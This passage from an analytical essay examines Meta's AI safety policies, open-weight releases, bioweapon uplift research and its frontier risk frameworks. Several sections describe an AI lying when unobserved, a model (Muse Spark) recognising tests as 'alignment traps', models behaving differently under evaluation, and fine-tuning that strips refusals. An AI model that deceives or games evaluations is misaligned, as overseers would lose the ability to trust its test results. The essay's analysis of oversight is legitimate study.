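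Zuckerberg called the situation a dilemma because any lab that refused to give its AI substantial computing power for self-improvement would fall behind. He hoped several labs would reach the same stage at around the same time. He also wanted companies to build enough computing capacity to compete on self-improvement while reserving a large majority of it for people's own goals. He wrote that labs should watch what a self-improving system was trying to do and coordinate if they saw signs of harm. But he did not consider it inherently harmful for an AI to direct its own goals, as long as people kept the greater share of power.

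Dividing up the hardware does not solve the problem he described. If a lab gave a tenth of its computing power to a self-improving system that became 100 times as efficient, that tenth would have about eleven times the effective computing power of the rest. People would still control most of the effective computing power only if the lab also applied the system's discoveries to the other nine-tenths, and other labs soon did the same.

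Zuckerberg did not predict the hundredfold gain or give a date for it. In the same essay he complained that America was slow to build energy and data centres, so he still saw power as a constraint. On Meta's October 2026 earnings call, he set a smaller, nearer target of making Muse's use of computing ten times as efficient within a year, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026).

### Whether scarce chips would hold back self-improvement

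Zuckerberg's remaining objection matters less if extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. A lab could then speed up its research by running more of them, each looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware. Otherwise, the new researchers will mostly wait for their turn to run experiments, as on Meta's ads team.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggests that research labour can readily replace computing power. A second model accounts for the growing size of the best AI systems, and therefore of realistic experiments on them. In that model, neither labour nor computing power can readily replace the other, so a shortage of chips would hold back the explosion. The data cover only four companies and the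 years before AI could do much research, so they do not show which model is right.

Experience inside the labs is also mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

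The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is a narrow basis for such a short timeline. But if they are right, the intelligence explosion will come before Hyperion's first gas plants are due to open.

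## Bioweapons, misuse and when Meta would withhold a model's weights

Zuckerberg doubted that any AI would leap ahead of the rest overnight, but he still worried that an untrustworthy actor, such as a hostile government or company, could have a much stronger AI than everyone else. He told Patel that this troubled him more than an AI system doing something bad. He said that concentrating AI in a few hands could be as dangerous as making it widespread. This balance-of-power argument is his main safety reason for releasing weights.

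Zuckerberg drew an analogy with computer security. Software is full of undiscovered holes, and a hacker who could go back a year or two in time, knowing every hole found since, could break into almost any system. A very intelligent AI might give its owner the same advantage. Open-source software helps society cope with ordinary hackers because many people inspect it and fixes soon reach banks, hospitals and governments. If strong AI were just as widespread, defenders could search for holes with tools as good as the attackers'.

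Patel asked how, mechanically, this would stop somebody from causing mayhem. Zuckerberg replied that an attacker with a weaker AI would succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. That is surely true, but attackers and defenders can both use a released model. Suppose it can find a security flaw in a program that 1,000 hospitals use. If 950 of them install the fix within a week, an attacker running the same model can still get into the other 50.

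In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg gave a better answer: defenders will have more computing power and can get more out of the same model. He also proposed that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers could repair critical systems before the public got access. This proposal is sensible, but it implies that defenders need a head start, not just equal access.

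The argument also supports wide access to AI more than it supports releasing weights. A hospital can pay for a closed model to defend itself, and will probably be better protected than with Muse Spark Open, which is weaker than the best closed models. The added benefit of having the weights is that no company can cut the hospital off. Zuckerberg cares about this a good deal, but it is a narrower benefit than keeping everyone at the same level.

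### Patel's objection about biology

Patel then asked what would happen if bioweapons were not like software. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg said, and he agreed that people were right to worry about biology. He said there could be a risk if there were no other AI to balance a sufficiently bad actor and understand the threat.

Engineers can copy a software fix to a million computers in hours, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested and manufactured before health workers can give it to people, one at a time, while the disease spreads. AI might shorten the design stage a lot, but much of the rest is physical work. Zuckerberg had made the same point about power plants when he explained why AI would not take off overnight.

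Earlier, Patel had also imagined someone showing a model a Petri dish and having it explain why a virus sample had failed to grow and what to change. Meta could train the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights could undo that training. "That's true," Zuckerberg said. He expected most people to use the model as Meta released it, but he also expected some people acting in bad faith to try to remove the protections.

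He was right that people can remove safeguards from released weights. How much this matters depends on the harm. If refusals deter nine out of ten would-be fraudsters, they prevent a lot of fraud. The same success rate is much less reassuring for a weapon that one determined group could use to kill thousands of people.

### What models add for a would-be attacker

In April 2024 Patel thought models were very far from giving the kind of help he described. A year later the Virology Capabilities Test measured something close to it. Its 322 questions, which use images as well as text, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

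But a model that can answer questions may not help a beginner do the work. Researchers measure this help as uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools they already had. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory over several weeks, attempting tasks that together resembled a virology project. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

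About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, so the models gave no measurable advantage overall. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though chance could explain the gap. Because so few people in either group completed the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

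The trial is the better guide to what a novice could have done in 2025, and its result is fairly reassuring. It is less informative about people with laboratory training who lack one piece of specialist knowledge, and they may gain more from a model that can outscore virologists. Models have also improved a lot since then.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Zuckerberg suggested not training the model on certain biological knowledge. This is attractive for open-weight models because a user who removed the refusals would still get little of that knowledge from the model.

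Researchers tested the idea in 2025 on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Then they tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after their initial training. The filtering did not noticeably harm performance on unrelated subjects.

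This is the best evidence that Zuckerberg had a workable answer to Patel, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does less for a model that can search the web or read a library of papers. Muse Spark Open is also more than 100 times as large as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be able to work out more of the missing material from the biology it did learn.

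Filtering out most of the virology will also make a model worse at some of the scientific work Zuckerberg wants it to support. In the August 2026 essay, he argued that giving people scientific capabilities is how science advances, and he hopes AI will help them develop treatments for their own diseases. Meta could offer the full model to approved researchers through an API and release a filtered one, but then everyone would no longer have the same power.

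### The rule for withholding weights

Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would not release a model if there were "some qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg found it hard to say in the abstract. He thought the useful question was which harms Meta could not mitigate, rather than which bad behaviours a model might show. Llama 2, for example, had learned things that could help people commit violence, and Meta had spent a lot of time training it not to help.

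Zuckerberg's model for this was social media, where Meta had identified 18 or 19 categories of harmful activity and built AI systems to detect them. Some adversaries adapted quickly. When Meta blocked one technique for interfering in elections, governments switched to another, but Zuckerberg thought Meta was at least winning that arms race.

The comparison leaves out that posts on Facebook pass through Meta's servers, so Meta can inspect them and improve its detection whenever attackers change their methods. It cannot do that for a copy of Llama on somebody else's machine, so Meta could mitigate some harms in a closed model but not in an open-weight one.

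Combined with "That's true", this makes his rule much stricter than he made it sound. Refusal training cannot count as mitigation against someone determined to remove it. If the model could help kill large numbers of people once its refusals were removed, Meta should withhold the weights unless it has left out the dangerous knowledge or has good reason to think that outside defences would stop an attack. Zuckerberg did not spell this out, and he did not name any capability that would trigger the rule.

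Later in the interview, Patel said he wished Meta had a framework like those of other AI companies, which had written down what they would do if they saw particular dangerous capabilities. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side" but said Meta was concentrating on harms it could already see, such as violence and fraud. He guessed that these would remain the main problems for the next generation of models and maybe the one after. He did not want theoretical risks to draw attention away from people who were being hurt now.

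"Meta's a big company," Patel replied. "You can handle both." That seems right, because writing down a threshold takes little work compared with the ongoing work of stopping fraud. It is also easier to do honestly before a finished model is waiting for release.

### Telling deception from hallucination

Patel also asked what Zuckerberg would do if Llama 4 lied during training because it thought nobody was watching. Zuckerberg said Meta mostly saw hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true, and he found it interesting to ask how anyone would tell lying from hallucination. He said the form of deception that worried him most was people using AI to spread misinformation.

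One way to tell deception from mistakes is to vary what the model is told about the consequences. Suppose testers ask a model 200 times whether it has finished a task that it has not finished, and in half the cases mention that somebody will check. If it falsely answers yes 30% of the time in both halves, it is probably making mistakes. If it does so 30% of the time when no check is mentioned and 5% when one is, deception becomes a much better explanation.

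This only works if the model does not realise that the exercise is a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, examined a version of Muse Spark shortly before its launch in April 2026. It found the highest rate of this "evaluation awareness" of any model it had observed. Muse Spark often labelled the scenarios "alignment traps", and its reasoning gave the fact of being tested as grounds for honest behaviour.

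That makes Muse Spark's honesty on those tests weaker evidence that it is honest elsewhere, though it does not show that the model is dishonest elsewhere. Developers rely heavily on tests when deciding whether to release a model's weights.

Zuckerberg argued that openness helps here because many outsiders can study a released model and tell Meta what they find. They can do much more with the weights than with an API. But their findings come too late to stop that release, so they mainly help Meta decide whether to release the next model.

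### Putting the rule in writing

Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, about ten months after Patel's request, and said it expected to update it. Version 1.1 sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk according to whether they could help cause specified catastrophes. The biological catastrophes ranged from people with little skill having known weapons of medium impact to experts making new high-impact weapons.

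*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarized Meta's main commitments. If a model gave significant uplift, Meta would mitigate the danger before releasing it. If a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not mitigate the danger, it would stop developing the model. The post called the mitigations unpromising, as far as Meta had described them, and the threshold for cyberattacks very high.

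The line between high and critical risk was also hard to draw. A high-risk model significantly improved someone's performance on tasks needed for a catastrophe but did not enable the catastrophe itself. But if a group lacked only that improvement, a high-risk model would enable the catastrophe.

In his July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* connected this to how easily guardrails can be removed and to the lack of control over who uses a downloaded model. The letter sounded more cautious than the interview, but he had already told Patel in 2024 that he was not committed to releasing everything.

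In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta said the new standards would apply to its frontier models whether they were open or closed. The instruction for a critical-risk model is now "Develop with Mitigations". The table of thresholds allows Meta to continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The explanation below the table is stricter and requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta would still have to stop without such safeguards, but it now starts from the assumption that work can continue, and it judges for itself whether the safeguards are good enough.

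Meta did make other parts of the framework more exact. For example, it set an illustrative standard for BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests that could support the development of biological weapons. A model above moderate risk should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against typical attempts to get around its safeguards. Meta may demand more from a more capable model. A model could meet this standard while giving unsafe answers to one in five of these requests, and to three in five when someone tries to get around its safeguards, which seems generous for biological weapons.

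Version 2 also has evaluators fine-tune the model, a step that Patel had assumed in his $10 billion question and said was missing in 2024. Meta now promises to train a model further in the dangerous subject before releasing its weights, to estimate the most a malicious user could do with it. Meta also promises to test its safeguards against people who can retrain the model.

The new section on loss of control covers two failures. Meta might become unable to judge a model's safety before deployment, perhaps because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, or unable to monitor the model once it is running. Meta considers these failures about as likely whatever the kind of deployment, including internal use. Withholding the weights therefore gives little protection against them, and a rule about releases has to cover development as well.

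### Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

Meta first applied version 2 to Muse Spark, which it kept closed. The company's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* included tests of situational awareness and of whether the model performed selectively. Meta concluded that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy and hazardous tendencies needed for the catastrophes the company had listed under cybersecurity and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, Meta relied on the model's refusals. Fortune (2026) reported a 98% refusal rate on one bioweapons benchmark, far above the BioTIER standard.

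Meta credited these refusals to filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and putting guardrails around the running system. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 2026) judged the same three layers of protection adequate for a later version, which Meta released inside its own assistant.

Only the filtering would reliably still work after Meta released the weights. The guardrails run on Meta's servers, so anyone running the model elsewhere won't have them unless they add their own. A refusal rate measured on the closed model is therefore weak evidence of what someone could do with a downloaded copy.

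When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights raised their own considerations. It had assessed the most severe risks under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and the model met the thresholds for release. Meta did not mention in the launch post whether testers had fine-tuned the model before the assessment. This matters because fine-tuning can undo that kind of safety training.

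Meta put detailed results in a model card, the technical summary that accompanies a model, and said it would soon publish a full evaluation report. By the time outsiders could read that report, many people would already have copies of the model that Meta could not recall.

### The August 2026 essay on misuse and governance

Two months before that release, Zuckerberg set out the balance-of-power argument at length. He asked readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, who could win even a bad case. He argued that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

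The lawyer example works because a trial has two sides, a judge and rules that both must follow. The victims of an engineered disease have no comparable chance to defend themselves, and having their own AI would not make them immune.

On biology, Zuckerberg called for humility because there are few precedents. He wrote that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused significant harm, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wanted AI companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, but he put more weight on government action. He wanted governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster.

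Controls on materials are a good idea whatever Meta releases, and they would also protect against people who don't use AI. Zuckerberg's plan to adjust if "harmful examples emerge" is weaker. For open-weight models, the first example might be an attack, and Meta could then change only its future releases. Meta's own framework is more careful because it requires the company to look for dangerous capabilities before anyone has misused them.

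Zuckerberg also changed who decides on releases. Under version 2, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk could approve a model for deployment. In the essay, he wrote that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta would give its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them.

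This gives someone outside the AI team a formal reason to ask whether testers fine-tuned a model and what they found. It is a weaker check on Zuckerberg. He acknowledged in the essay that Meta is a founder-controlled company, and he holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors who would have to block a release he wanted owe their seats to him.
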